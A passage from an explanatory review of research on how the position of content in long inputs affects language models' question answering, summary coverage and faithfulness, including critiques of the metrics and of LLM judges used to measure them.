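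Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when the problems are unanswered, their position effect could be described more narrowly as interference from similar questions. This seems right, and it limits what the test shows about faithfulness. A person handed a long sheet of unanswered problems might also answer the last one unless the instructions were very clear. The closest everyday risk is probably in documents with many parts of the same form, such as a report with twelve monthly tables. A model asked about June might faithfully copy the figure from December's table instead.

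### Similar sentences within one document

Real documents also contain similar passages that models can confuse. In MGAL's gap-filling test on United Nations reports, Li and colleagues mixed invented distractors with the genuine sentences. The models chose an invented distractor in 6% to 15% of answers and a genuine sentence that belonged in a different gap in 22% to 45%. Accuracy was 16% when the most confusing distractors came first in the list of options and 24% when they came last.

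The evidence conflicts on which part of the document was easiest. According to the paper's main text, most models did best on gaps in the middle and left gaps unfilled most often near the start. But when the scores in its full results are averaged by region, only four of the 12 models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Small-3.2) did best in the middle, and the other eight did best at the start. Li and colleagues don't treat the supposed peak in the middle as a sign of good comprehension. They suggest that sentences there are easier to place because they tend to contain concrete names and facts that match the neighbouring text.

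MGAL also includes questions about single paragraphs, and position made little difference on these. The gap between a model's best and worst regions ranged from 0.3 points for Doubao-Seed-1.6 to 7.7 for GLM-4.5, and nine of the 12 models did worst in the middle. Each region again had its own questions, which may account for part of these gaps. The models used the documents, since average accuracy fell from 73% to 31% without them.

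One MGAL experiment did isolate position by moving only the instructions and the list of candidate sentences, which normally came after the document. Moving them to just after the opening section, or to the middle, raised accuracy for nearby gaps and lowered it for those further away. Some of the advantage of the end in other tests may therefore come from being close to the question, which users usually put last.

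### The newest models

No position sweep of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 seems to have appeared in the research literature by early December 2026. Developers' own reports are unlikely to include one. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked what DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and Zhipu had published with their flagship models. None listed a score from any of seven well-known families of long-context tests in its main results, though all listed coding and agent scores.

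The best available evidence therefore comes from the 2026 models in the table above, which lost little among worked solutions and a lot among unanswered problems. The newest closed models are stronger and may have smaller losses or none.

A more useful sweep would also check what the model relied on. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes such a design, based on NoLiMa. It plants a fact at the start, one third or two thirds of the way through, or at the end of a text of 10,000 to a million characters, and the model must cite the planted sentence as well as answer the question. In one variant, the text contains a second planted statement that contradicts common knowledge. This would reveal when a model answers from memory, which a test that scores only the answer would not.

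## Which parts of a source reach the summary

A test of a lookup question can check whether the model used the one right passage, but a summary has no single right passage. Position can influence what the model leaves out of a summary without making any statement less accurate. Studies of lead bias measure which parts of a source a summary uses, so they cannot show that a model reports the opening more accurately than the rest.

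### Tracing a summary back to its source

Models rephrase what they summarise, which makes it hard to tell which part of the source a sentence came from. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Sun and colleagues, 2023; published 2024) uses the words shared by the summary and the source as a clue. It covers six models from 2023 and early 2024 (Flan-UL2, Llama-2 7B and 13B, Xgen-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5) and ten datasets, which include news articles, Reddit posts, scientific papers, government reports and television transcripts. Each dataset has human-written summaries for comparison.

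The researchers divided each source into 20 equal parts. For every pair of neighbouring words in a summary, they found every place the pair occurred in the source. If a summary of a 60-page council report contains "budget shortfall", and the report uses the phrase once on page 2 and three times on page 55, that makes one match near the start and three near the end. A summary that drew evenly on its source would have about 5% of its matches in each part.

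On eight of the ten datasets, the human summaries drew somewhat more on the opening of the source. Word pairs in the models' summaries were far more likely than those in the human summaries to come from the first 20% of the source, especially on Reddit posts, scientific papers, government reports and XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The human and model distributions differed significantly in 51 of the 55 combinations of model and dataset.

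Part of that gap arises because many of the longer sources did not fit in the models' context windows, so the models saw only the beginning. Ravaut and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis on only the text each model could see. They split this text into ten parts and matched each summary to the set of source sentences that shared the most words with it. Sentences from the first and last tenths were heavily over-represented among the matches. On medical papers and television transcripts, every model showed a clear U-shape.

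The five models tested on long sources had context windows of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the last tenth of the visible text came from different parts of the source depending on the model. The most important content is unlikely to have fallen just before every cut-off. The models may also have drawn on the end of the visible text because it was followed immediately by a repeat of the instruction to summarise.

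In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue that word matching misses content that a summary has heavily rephrased, a weakness that Ravaut and colleagues acknowledge. They used a model that reads a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how well they match, and their results challenge the claim that summaries neglect the middle. Word matching could also exaggerate lead bias. An introduction often states in general terms what later pages set out in detail, so a sentence that condenses those pages may share more words with the introduction than with the pages themselves. But this would affect human summaries too, so it does not easily explain why the models leaned further towards the opening than people did.

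The lead bias also looks small on some measures. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), summaries had average similarity scores of 0.828 to 0.860 with the beginning of their sources, 0.822 to 0.842 with the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 with the end. On product reviews and news interviews, only about 4% to 8% of summaries favoured the beginning over the middle by 5% or more.

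### Replacing the middle of the input

Tracing shows where a summary's words appear in the source, but it can't separate the effect of position from that of content, because ordinary documents have different content in different places. Ravaut and colleagues dealt with this by rearranging sets of documents. In one test, they put a single relevant document among unrelated ones, labelled each as relevant or irrelevant, and told the model to summarise only the relevant one. Scores dropped noticeably when the relevant document was neither first nor last. Flan-UL2 did best with it at the end, Xgen-7B and Mistral-7B with it at the beginning, and the Llama-2 models and GPT-3.5 with it at either end.

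The other test kept the first and last documents and replaced the rest with random documents from other sets. It used 329 sets of seven scientific abstracts (Multi-XScience) and 219 sets of five news articles (Multi-News). The researchers also gave the models the first and last documents with nothing in between. The table gives each model's average over five quality measures, as a percentage of its score with all the original documents.

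| Model | Abstracts: first and last only | Abstracts: unrelated middle | News: first and last only | News: unrelated middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 78.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.5 | 98.1 | 93.9 | 86.1 |
| Xgen-7B | 99.8 | 88.9 | 92.7 | 79.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.8 | 90.6 | 100.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.4 | 95.6 | 92.8 | 89.8 |

Llama-2-13B kept 98% of its score on the abstracts even though five of the seven documents were irrelevant. Ravaut and colleagues conclude from this and the previous test that models largely ignore the middle of their input.

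The table shows that, on the abstracts, models did almost as well with only the first and last documents as with all seven, so the middle five added little that these measures could detect. This doesn't show that models ignored the middle, because a model could have processed those documents fully and scored the same. With unrelated documents in the middle, every model scored lower than with the first and last documents alone, by as much as 20 points for Mistral-7B on news. That would not have happened if models ignored the middle. Either unrelated content got into the summaries or the extra length made them worse.

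The averages also obscure differences between the five measures. When Llama-2-13B summarised abstracts with an unrelated middle, its score for facts shared with the human summary fell by 14%, but a 9% rise in its factual consistency score offset much of that in the average. The 14% fall is more relevant to coverage, and on news the same score fell by 18%.

### When the opening deserves more space

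Favouring the opening of a source is sometimes appropriate. News reporters put the main facts first, so a good summary of a news story should draw heavily on its first paragraphs. *Earlier Isn't Always Better* (2019) compared summarisation datasets from several fields and found a strong link between position and importance in news but not elsewhere. The link was so strong that some older systems gained little from the text itself. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites a system that scored 40.08 on a standard word-overlap measure when given only the position of each sentence, and 41.31 when also given the sentences themselves.

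Even within news, the usefulness of sentence position depends on the dataset. *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* (2021) reports that hiding sentence positions from a summarisation system considerably lowered its performance on CNN/DM, a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles, but raised it on XSum. The opening of an article was a good guide to the important content in CNN/DM but a misleading one in XSum.

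Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, measure a model's position bias relative to human summaries. They match each summary sentence to the source sentence it most resembles, note which tenth of the source that sentence is in, and compare the resulting distributions for human and model summaries. The bias is how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. A model whose distribution matches the human one has no bias by this definition, even if both take half their sentences from the first tenth of an article. If the model took half its sentences from the last tenth instead, it would have a large bias.

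By this standard, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-13B showed little bias on CNN/DM, a second news collection or Reddit posts. On XSum, however, the human summaries drew evenly on the whole article, while the models' summaries drew mostly on the beginning. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that compressing a long article into one or two sentences leads a model to pick something from near the start. XSum's design may also contribute, because its human summaries are the articles' introductory sentences, which are removed from the text that the models receive.

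These results seem to conflict with those of Ravaut and colleagues, who found that the same two models relied more on the opening than people did, on CNN/DM as well as the other datasets. The two findings may be largely compatible, because a small difference between distributions can be statistically significant with up to 1,000 articles per dataset, and Chhabra and colleagues were measuring the size of the difference. *Extractive Summarization via ChatGPT for Faithful Summary Generation* (2023) also found, in a test on 1,000 CNN/DM articles, that the sentences ChatGPT chose to copy were closer to the start than the sentences that best matched the human summaries.

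### Shuffled inputs

If the input is in random order, its opening is no more likely to be important than the rest, so any preference for it must come from the model. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, tested for this preference using tweets on 25 topics. Each topic had 90 tweets, 30 from each of three groups labelled in the dataset as African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. Five older summarisation models, including BART and Pegasus, wrote five-sentence summaries, as did GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus. Olabisi and Agrawal then counted the words that each summary shared with each tweet.

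When the tweets were in mixed order, neither the human nor the model summaries favoured the beginning, but the preference appeared when the researchers grouped the tweets by dialect. BART, LED and Primera, which date from 2019 to 2021, shared up to three times as many words with the tweets at the start. T5, Pegasus and GPT-3.5 showed a weak preference.

The grouping also affected whose tweets the summaries represented. Olabisi and Agrawal scored the similarity between each summary and each group's tweets, and measured unfairness as the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Averaged over the seven models, this gap was 0.04 in mixed order and 0.09 to 0.14 when one group came first. Claude 3 Opus changed least, with a gap of 0.05 in mixed order and 0.05 or 0.06 with the tweets grouped. Standard measures of writing quality hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have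 missed the problem.

Grouping made a difference, which is puzzling because a model that simply preferred early text should have preferred it in mixed order too. Olabisi and Agrawal think the models favour the start only when the text there is linguistically similar. That may be right, but the test had only 25 topics, and counting shared words is an imprecise way to tell which tweet a summary used, since tweets about the same event share many words. The safest reading is that lead bias in news summaries does not necessarily carry over to other material.

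### The same articles in a different order

Shuffling whole news articles also helps separate the effect of position from that of importance, because each article keeps its own opening wherever it is placed. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, December 2025) used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. The model received each set in all six possible orders and was asked each time for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words, for a total of 240 overviews.

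Ma compared every overview with each of its three source articles using three metrics. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording, BERTScore measures similarity in meaning, and SummaC estimates whether the article supports the overview's statements. The table gives the percentage of the variation in scores that the article's position accounted for.

| Measure | Supportive article | Neutral article | Opposed article | Statistically significant? |
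|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning (BERTScore) | 7.2 | 7.1 | 3.8 | Yes, all three |
| Shared wording (ROUGE-L) | 3.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | No |
| Factual consistency (SummaC) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | No |

The overviews were closest in meaning to whichever article came first. Its BERTScore was 0.02 to 0.04 higher than when the same kind of article came second or third, with no significant difference between second and third place. This primacy effect in selection is small, but it could matter on a contested subject, where an overview meant to be neutral would lean slightly towards the article that a search engine happened to list first.

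The wording result is less clear, and for supportive articles it narrowly missed significance. Ma's analysis treated the 240 overviews as independent, although each set of articles produced six of them. Comparing each article only with itself in other positions would have controlled for differences between articles and might have detected a smaller effect.

The consistency result, the one that bears on faithfulness, shows no advantage for the first article, but the test could easily have missed a difference. SummaC compared the whole overview with one article at a time, so a sentence that accurately reported the second article counted against the overview in the comparison with the first. Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each summary sentence against all the documents. Ma's experiment therefore gives some evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash used more of the first article, but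 almost none about whether it reported that article more accurately.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found no effect of article order in 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They gave the models sets of news articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, putting a different leaning first each time, and compared the results with a random order. None of 195 statistical tests showed a difference. However, they measured properties of the whole summary, such as the share of neutral sentences or the balance between political leanings, and did not check how much of each article reached it. They could well have missed an effect as small as Ma's.

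### Tests of newer models

Some of the most recent work suggests that summaries draw more on the end of the source. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026. The novels averaged about 147,000 tokens, with the longest at 488,000, far longer than the sources in most earlier studies. A separate model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described, and its matches agreed fairly well with human matches for four of the novels.

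On a scale from 0 at the start of the book to 1 at the end, the human summaries had an average position of 0.54, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 0.57. The difference is small, but GPT-5.4's summaries had a noticeable spike in the final part of the book. Human summarisers spread their attention more evenly, even though novels resolve their plots at the end, which could justify some extra attention there.

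The models also wrote summaries from the title and author alone, which they could attempt because the novels are old and famous. The average position was 0.53 without the text and 0.56 to 0.57 with it, so giving a model the whole book moved its attention towards the end, where the request to summarise came. Two smaller models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also gave the beginning extra weight.

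Better models left out fewer chapters. Qwen 2.5 7B's summaries omitted 43% of chapters, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 24% and GPT-5.4's 17%, compared with 22% for the human summaries. GPT-5.4's summaries were also longer than the human ones, which gave them room to cover more chapters.

Position has no consistent effect on video summaries. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, gave nine models two or four short videos at once and asked for a summary of each. They rotated the videos so that each appeared in every position, and measured how much of a human description each summary covered. With pairs of household videos, GPT-5.4 covered the first video much better, while Gemini 3.1 Pro covered the second much better. With four, both effects nearly disappeared. Each setting used only 27 groups of videos, so chance probably accounts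 for some of these differences.

In 38 of the 54 results for inputs of four videos, coverage was lower for the two middle videos than for the first and last. The difference was always less than 5 percentage points, and in most results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the middle videos had higher coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro also covered the later videos more than the earlier ones in all six of its four-video settings.

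In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (October 2026) tested which parts of a text models select, without asking for a summary. They had GPT-5.6-terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen-3.8-27B, with reasoning mode off, pick out the most important clauses in 32 English texts, from conversations to textbooks. A clause counted as important if at least one of five human summaries used it. Without an example, the models found 16%, 33% and 9% of the important clauses respectively. They missed the most important clauses at the start of documents, and there was no "lost in the middle" pattern. The human summaries may have drawn heavily on the openings, leaving more to miss there, though a model with a strong lead bias should have found those clauses most easily.

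## Whether the opening of a source is summarised most faithfully

Wan and colleagues (preprint 2024, published 2025) ran the most direct test of whether models summarise the opening of a source more faithfully than the rest. Their results give only weak support for this. On several datasets, the summaries were least faithful to the middle of the input. When the researchers moved the most important document to different positions, putting it first never produced the most faithful summaries. The judge they used to score the summaries agreed with human annotators only somewhat more often than chance, so small differences in its scores mean little.

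### How the measure works

Wan and colleagues give each summary sentence its highest score against any document and average these scores over the summary. For a scientific article, each section counts as a document. As a formula:

faithfulness = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ J(dᵢ, sⱼ)

Here m is the number of sentences, and J is 1 if the judge finds that document dᵢ supports sentence sⱼ and 0 if not.

The table below applies this to their example of five documents and five faithful sentences, but with a wrong number in sentence 4. That sentence is about document 4, and because of the error no document supports it.

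| | Doc 1 | Doc 2 | Doc 3 | Doc 4 | Doc 5 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentence 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentence 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentence 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The last column is correct at 80%, because four of the five sentences are faithful. The averages for the separate documents mix faithfulness with coverage. If three of the five sentences came from document 1, its average would be 60%, even if those sentences were no more accurate than the others.

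Plotting faithfulness by position also requires assigning each summary sentence to a source document. This is easy for a supported sentence, but sentence 4 scores zero against all five documents, so its scores don't favour any of them. A judge that returned a probability would usually break the tie, probably in favour of document 4, since a sentence with one wrong number still resembles its source. But a wholly invented sentence could be assigned to any document on a similar topic. Wan and colleagues define the verdict as yes or no and do not explain how they assign unsupported sentences. This is a gap because those sentences are the errors that the curve is supposed to locate.

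A sentence that accurately combines facts from documents 2 and 5 is also counted as an error when it is checked against each document separately, because neither document supports all of it. If documents 1 and 3 both state a fact, either could be recorded as its source. The overlap between documents, measured by shared words on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 18 for Multi-News to 41 for DiverseSumm, a dataset in which ten news articles cover the same event.

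The researchers checked their method in two ways. First, they assigned sentences to positions with SuperPAL, a model trained to match summary sentences to source sentences. Its results had a correlation of 0.74 with the original ones and gave curves of the same shape. This partly answers Rahimi and colleagues' objection to word matching, since SuperPAL and the judge can both recognise a rephrased sentence. Second, they replaced the original judge with GPT-4o on four datasets, and the curves again kept their shape. The assignment of invented sentences to positions remains uncertain, but the curves do not depend on one particular tool.

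### The judge's own errors

To choose a judge, Wan and colleagues collected 1,020 summaries from eight datasets that people had already labelled for faithfulness. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o reached 64.1% when it read all the documents at once and 63.3% when it read them one at a time and kept the highest score. MiniCheck, a much smaller model built to check claims against documents, also reached 63.3% with the one-at-a-time method. Wan and colleagues used MiniCheck for their main results because it was cheaper.

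These averages combine very different scores. MiniCheck scored 84.8% on medical papers from PubMed, 62.3% on scientific papers from arXiv, 56.6% on Multi-News and 49.3% on DiverseSumm, where it could not tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. The DiverseSumm summaries came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two open chat models, whereas most of the scientific ones came from older systems such as BART and PEGASUS. MiniCheck therefore did worst on the summaries most like those it later had to score. The labelled collection did not include Multi-XScience or SummHay, two of the six datasets in the position analysis.

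Random mistakes by the judge would only flatten a position curve, but mistakes that depend on a passage's position could bend it into a U. To look for such mistakes, the researchers sorted each set of documents by similarity to the summary and put the most similar one first, in the middle or last. The summaries and human labels stayed the same, so a judge with no position effect would have given the same verdicts each time. The table gives GPT-4o's balanced accuracy when it read all the documents at once.

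| Dataset | Key document first | Middle | Last | Original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| ChemSumm | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 63.4 |
| PubMed | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 | 80.1 |
| Multi-News | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| DiverseSumm | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 57.4 |

The largest change from the original order was a 7.8-point improvement on Multi-News, where GPT-4o barely beat guessing with the articles in their original random order and did better with the key article first. Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy was 63.3% with the key document first, 63.1% with it last and 61.7% with it in the middle, which does not support Wan and colleagues' interpretation that the judge favours the start. The samples are also small, with 90 summaries for Multi-News and 40 for PubMed, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. The test does show that document order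 can change this judge's verdicts, so the judge is a poor tool for measuring position effects in summaries.

Judging one document at a time removes this problem, because there is no document order to affect the judge, and it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.8 points. The judge could still miss evidence because of where the evidence appears within a document. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on this by inserting the evidence for a claim at 11 depths in unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The inputs had four lengths, from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across these lengths for two of the models, on a dataset where guessing would score about 50%.

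| Model | Evidence at the start | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69–75% | 52–63% | 67–76% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80–84% | 76–83% | 70–81% |

The smaller model, about the size of MiniCheck, was close to guessing in the worst case when the evidence was halfway through the input. A judge like that would make summaries look less faithful to the middle of a long document than they were. The effect on the results of Wan and colleagues is probably smaller, because a section of an arXiv paper in their data is about 1,550 tokens long, shorter than the shortest input in this test.

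Newer judges are also sensitive to order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the better of two summaries, then picked again with the order swapped. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same slot both times in 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%. This bias does not affect the position curves, since no judge there compares two summaries, but it would affect a study that ranked summaries in pairs.

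### Faithfulness by position

Wan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. Each model summarised 100 inputs from each of five datasets. For the sixth, SummHay, which has 100 documents per input, the researchers saved money by scoring existing summaries from GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table lists the datasets from shortest to longest input.

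| Dataset | Documents per input | Words per input | Random order? | Pattern in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-XScience | 5 abstracts | 805 | Yes | Mainly primacy |
| PubMed | 5 sections of one paper | 2,850 | No | U-shaped |
| Multi-News | 5 articles | 4,926 | Yes | U-shaped |
| ArXiv | 5 sections of one paper | 5,826 | No | U-shaped; strong primacy for Mixtral |
| DiverseSumm | 10 articles | 7,562 | Yes | Closer to a straight line |
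| SummHay | 100 documents | 87,913 | Yes | Differs by model |

The paper describes Multi-XScience inconsistently. The main text counts it among four datasets with a U-shape, while the appendix reports a strong advantage for the start and attributes the lack of a U to the short inputs. The appendix's account fits the other checks better, including the one with SuperPAL.

The U-shape on PubMed and ArXiv is weak evidence of a position effect. Papers usually open with an introduction and end with a conclusion, and both tend to make general statements that are easy to restate. The sections between them contain the methods, the measurements and most of the numbers, so a model with no position bias would probably still make more mistakes there. The datasets with randomly ordered documents don't have this problem, so the dip in the middle of Multi-News is better evidence that position matters, and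 the primacy on Multi-XScience is the best evidence in the study that the opening is summarised most faithfully.

Even for Multi-News, the samples are modest. A model's 100 summaries contain about 850 sentences, or 170 for each of the five positions, and fewer for the middle if models draw on it less. At a faithfulness of around 90%, a difference of up to about 6 points between two positions could be due to chance for any one model. Several models show the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though they all share the same inputs and the same judge.

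On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to documents in the middle of the input. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to the middle than to either end, though its average score was lower than theirs. The summaries averaged 52 words, so each could cover only a few of the 100 documents.

Wan and colleagues suggest that length explains much of the variation. They propose that the start is summarised most faithfully in short inputs, the U-shape appears as inputs grow, and models concentrate on the end of very long inputs. The order of the table fits this up to ArXiv, but the longer DiverseSumm does not. They attribute this exception to its instructions, which ask for a synthesis across all the articles. Models also seem to favour the start when selecting content from short inputs. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and o3, at most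 50 short sentences to write from, and all six drew most on the first quarter and least on the last.

### Moving the most important document

A curve by position compares different documents. Reordering the same documents is closer to a position sweep. Wan and colleagues did this for GPT-4o on five datasets. They ranked the documents by similarity to a human-written summary, then had the model summarise each set with the highest-ranked document first, in the middle or last. The table gives the faithfulness of the whole summary.

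| Dataset | Original order | Key document first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Multi-News | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Multi-XScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries were generally most faithful when the documents were in their original order or the important document came first. Their scores support this only for the original order, and only on Multi-News and Multi-XScience. Putting the important document first did not give the highest score on any of the five datasets, and it beat putting it last only on PubMed, by 0.4 points.

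On the four datasets other than SummHay, faithfulness scores with the key document first and last differ by 0.2 to 0.6 points, which is well within chance given the roughly 700 to 850 sentences behind each score. Averaged over these four datasets, faithfulness was 85.4% with the key document first and 85.7% with it last.

The abstract's other conclusion, that summaries are less faithful when the important document is in the middle, holds on some datasets. The middle position scored lowest on Multi-News and clearly lowest on Multi-XScience, where it was 5.5 points below the first position and 6.1 below the last. But it scored highest on both sets of scientific papers, and higher than the first position on SummHay. For the papers, sorting by importance also moves the other sections, so putting the key section in the middle puts less important ones at the ends. That could explain the middle's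 higher scores there, though the differences are 2 points or less and may be noise.

SummHay is the exception in both the direction and the size of its effect. GPT-4o's summaries were 21.9 points more faithful when the key documents were at the end of the input than at the start. Assuming roughly 2,000 tokens per 1,500 words, the inputs were about 117,000 tokens long and nearly filled GPT-4o's 128,000-token window. This agrees with Veseli and colleagues' finding that, in question answering, the start lost its advantage as the window filled up but the end did not.

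These scores apply to whole summaries and do not show which documents the accurate sentences came from. If the key document is last and the model uses it heavily, the summary may score well because that document is easy to report, whether or not its position affected how the model treated it. The test does show whether moving the most important document to the top gives a user a more faithful summary, and for GPT-4o in 2024 it did not.

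### Adding documents one at a time

The idea that length changes the pattern comes partly from another experiment by Wan and colleagues. They had each model summarise one document, then the same document plus another, and so on, scoring each summary against the documents the model had received so far. On Multi-XScience, faithfulness fell as the abstracts accumulated. On PubMed and ArXiv, it fell at first and then recovered. On Multi-News, it rose steadily for most models. The researchers think a model may start to focus on later documents once the input passes a certain length.

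The measure could produce part of that recovery. Each sentence keeps its highest score over all the documents, so adding a document can raise a sentence's score but never lower it. Each extra document gives a fallible judge another chance to accept an invented sentence. If the judge wrongly accepted such a sentence 1% of the time for each document, and its mistakes were independent, about 5% of invented sentences would pass with five documents and about 63% with 100. Real mistakes are not independent, but the pass rate would still rise with more documents, so comparing faithfulness between short and long inputs is riskier than comparing different orders of the same input.

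The content of the scientific papers could also explain their results. Their final section is often a conclusion that restates the main findings in plain terms. A model that receives it can copy from an accurate short version, which would improve the summary wherever the conclusion appeared. Separating these explanations would have required adding the same sections in a different order.

### Key content that comes late

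Ravaut and colleagues studied sources whose important content happened to come early or late. They found the source sentences that best matched each human summary and averaged those sentences' distances from the start of the source, in words. They then correlated this average with several quality scores for the models' summaries. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores always rise as the key content moves later, −1 that they always fall, and 0 that there is no relation.

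The table compares two of those scores. SummaC measures consistency, and the other score measures facts shared with the human summary, which is closer to coverage. Each figure is an average over five datasets. The short inputs fit within 2,000 tokens.

| Model | Short inputs: consistency | Short inputs: shared facts | Long inputs: consistency | Long inputs: shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 0.19 | −0.10 | – | – |
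| Llama-2-7B | 0.29 | −0.09 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.28 | −0.09 | 0.13 | −0.18 |
| Xgen-7B | 0.10 | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | −0.08 | 0.08 | −0.18 |

On short inputs, summaries tended to be more consistent with the source when the key content came later. This held for 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and the correlation was above 0.5 for five of the six models on XSum. On long inputs, consistency showed no common trend. The number of shared facts fell as the key content came later, on both short and long inputs.

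Lead bias explains much of this. A model that writes mainly from the opening can produce a faithful summary that omits the content a human would choose from further down. That accounts for the fall in shared facts but not the rise in consistency. The most likely cause of the rise is article length, since key content can only appear 900 words in if the article is longer than that. SummaC compares summary sentences with individual source sentences, so a longer article gives it more places to find support. The positive correlations are therefore not good evidence that models report late content more accurately, but they do contradict the simple prediction that faithfulness falls as important content moves away from the start.

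In a cleaner test from the same study, Ravaut and colleagues moved a single relevant document through a set of unrelated ones and asked for a summary of that document only. Their consistency scores from this test matter most for faithfulness, because they scored each summary against the relevant document alone, so neither the order of the input nor the amount of other text could affect the judge. The scores dropped when the relevant document was in the middle, in some cases to well below a baseline that paired inputs with summaries at random.

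The researchers also had GPT-3.5 judge its own Multi-News summaries. Coherence and general quality stayed high at every position. Informativeness and attributability (how well the source supports the summary's statements) were both higher at the beginning and end than in the middle.

A low score in this test can mean that the model described the relevant document inaccurately or that it accurately described the wrong one. The second seems likely when a score falls below the random baseline, since a summary that got a few details of the right document wrong should still match it better than a summary of a different document. So this sweep shows that several models from 2023 and early 2024 had trouble finding or keeping to a document in the middle, but not that they misreported it once they had found it. The best position differed from model to model, so the sweep also doesn't show that the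 start is generally better than the end.

### Answers with cited evidence

It is hard to know which source passage a statement in a summary depends on. In *Attribute or Abstain*, Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) used five tasks where people had already marked the passage that supports the right answer, such as questions about research papers, claims about contracts and findings of clinical trials. They had five models respond and point to their evidence, then grouped the responses by how far into the document the marked passage appeared. For a sixth task, summarising US government reports, they estimated which passages were the evidence by word matching. Average document length ranged from about 1,300 to 8,500 words across the tasks.

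Responses tended to get worse the later the evidence appeared, with no recovery at the end. Of the 60 correlations between position and response quality, covering five models, six datasets and two ways of producing citations, 41 were negative. Only ten were statistically significant, all of them negative. Five of those ten came from the government reports, where the score was word overlap with a human summary and so mostly measured which content the model selected. For GPT-4, tested on only 100 examples per dataset, 11 of the 12 correlations were slightly positive and none was significant.

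Some coefficients are strongly negative, such as −0.95 for Flan-T5 on the government reports, but a correlation measures how steady a decline is, not how steep. The tests also compare different questions, and those whose evidence comes late may be harder, for example if a paper's most technical results are at the end.

Buchmann and colleagues also measured the quality of the cited evidence, which on some tasks meant asking whether the cited passages supported the response. Evidence quality is much closer to faithfulness than answer correctness is, and it showed no clear dependence on position. Models seem to have picked the wrong answer more often when the evidence came late, without becoming worse at citing support for what they wrote. The judge was also more reliable here, with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 83% against human labels on the three datasets the researchers checked, probably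 because it had to compare a short answer with a few cited paragraphs rather than a whole document.

The researchers expected a U-shape and suggest they found none because their inputs were coherent documents, whereas the 2023 lookup experiment used a list of separate passages. However, Wan and colleagues found a U-shape with coherent papers, so coherence cannot be the whole explanation. The two studies measured different things, and both used documents whose sections differ in difficulty.

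### Newer models

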